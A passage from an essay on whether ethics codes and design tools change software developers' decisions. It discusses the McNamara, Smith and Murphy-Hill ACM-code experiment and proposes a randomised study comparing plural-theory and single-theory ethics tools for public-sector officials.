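The clearest experiment on decisions, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested a code of ethics with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant had to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

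Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most adapted from earlier research or from questions that programmers had posted online. In each, they could pick one of two actions or say they were unsure. One situation resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Another resembled a dispute over an engineer who took home the code for a self-driving car.

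| Decision | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that cheats a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

Students and professionals who had the code did not answer significantly differently from those who didn't in any of the 11 situations. For the students, McNamara and colleagues could check who had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that introduced it. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

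The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. On a question about the duty to report a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose the first of the two actions, against 59 per cent of those without it, and the students' answers differed by a similar amount in the same direction. That could easily be chance, particularly with 11 questions, but it could also be a real effect that a larger study would find. Any effect of the code was also harder to detect because the people without it had read that their employer cared about ethics.

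A second result may be more useful to designers. After answering the questions, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had been willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may choose better if they can connect a decision to a similar one in the news. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who follow such stories may already care more about ethics, and those who had just agreed to write the software may have avoided mentioning Volkswagen.

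Still, the result fits the practitioners' requests for examples. It also suggests that a form could easily include a short account of an office that bought similar software and ended up accusing innocent people.

The experiment tested a code, which is only a list of principles, so it doesn't show that canvases and question sets fail. Those tools make people apply a principle to their own product, which reading a code doesn't require. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier studies of codes and business decisions also had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices and others finding no effect. The classes on eating meat give more reason for hope, but students can give up meat without first persuading a manager, as someone changing a product may have to.

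Wong and colleagues cite Madaio and colleagues' finding that pressure to release products quickly discouraged practitioners from raising concerns. Morley and colleagues found that fewer than two-thirds of respondents felt they had enough time to think through ethical implications, knew whom to approach with a concern, or felt confident that anyone would listen. So a tool may fail to change decisions even if everyone in the workshop has noticed the problem. Requiring managers to answer each serious objection in writing might fix this, but better questions won't.

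### The comparison still to run

None of these experiments compares a tool that has several moral theories with a tool that has only one, or compares trained and untrained users of the same tool. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came closest to the second comparison by testing philosophers against other academics, but they gave participants puzzles rather than a tool.

Researchers could test both things at once by giving teams of officials the same file on a fraud system. They would randomly assign each team to use a tool with several lenses, use a tool based on one theory, or list everyone the system could affect and what might go wrong. The list is essential because it may have been all EuroTravel needed. All the teams would have the same amount of time, and both tools would have the same number of questions, so that the plural tool couldn't do better just because it was longer.

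The one-theory tool would need several versions. If it were always consequentialist and the plural tool did better, the reason might only be that the questions about consequences were badly written, or that people need a reminder about rights. Some teams should therefore use a form based entirely on duties, and others one based on character.

Half the teams with each tool would also receive two hours of training in practical ethics, including how to distinguish what people want from what they ought to do. The other half would spend two hours learning something else useful, such as contract law. Otherwise the trained teams might do better only because they had received attention.

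The file should contain real problems for the teams to find, which the researchers could take from systems that have already gone wrong. If they invented one problem for each lens, the plural tool would almost certainly win. They could ask claimants and investigators who had not seen the tools which problems mattered most. People who didn't know which tool a team had used would mark the answers. These markers would need clear instructions and some practice, given how little the Farsight raters agreed with each other.

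Counting the problems each team found would show whether teams noticed more. To learn whether they decided differently, the researchers would need at least two cases. In one, a technical appendix would reveal that the software flags people with foreign surnames. Every team should reject that software, so the researchers could say which tool led to better decisions. The other case would offer a choice between a more accurate system and a more private one. Either choice would be acceptable, so the researchers could instead compare the teams' reasons and see how often teams with the same tool agreed.

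Studies might find that teams agree less often when they use a plural tool. If 80 per cent of teams with a one-theory tool choose the same one of two systems, two teams picked at random will agree 68 per cent of the time. If the figure is 60 per cent with the plural tool, two teams will agree only 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. That need not be a serious fault if both systems are acceptable.

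If using several lenses increased the number of problems teams found by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, the researchers would need about 64 teams per tool to have a good chance of detecting it. With three kinds of tool and four people per team, that makes 192 teams and 768 people. The same teams could show whether training helps in general, but testing whether it helps more with the plural tool than with a simple list would take several times as many. Such a study would be expensive, but it would cost far less than a national benefits system.

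This experiment would still test efficacy, because the teams would not be buying anything. Researchers could next introduce the better tool in real offices in a random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. They could count rejected purchases, changes to contracts and successful appeals by claimants. Berman and colleagues discuss problems with such trials. Staff may take the tool with them when they move to an office that is still waiting, and designers may keep changing the tool during the trial. Where a random order is impossible, researchers can compare how much results changed in offices with and without the tool. For that they need figures from before the tool arrived, which few of the tools reviewed by Ayling and Chapman would lead anyone to collect.

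A single office can run a much smaller test. Each reviewer writes down a provisional decision before opening the canvas and a final one afterwards, with the reason for any change. If reviewers change their minds, the cause might be the discussion rather than the canvas. But if they have reviewed a dozen systems and nobody has changed a decision, asked for a different design or added a condition to a contract, the office has good reason to doubt that the canvas is worth the time.
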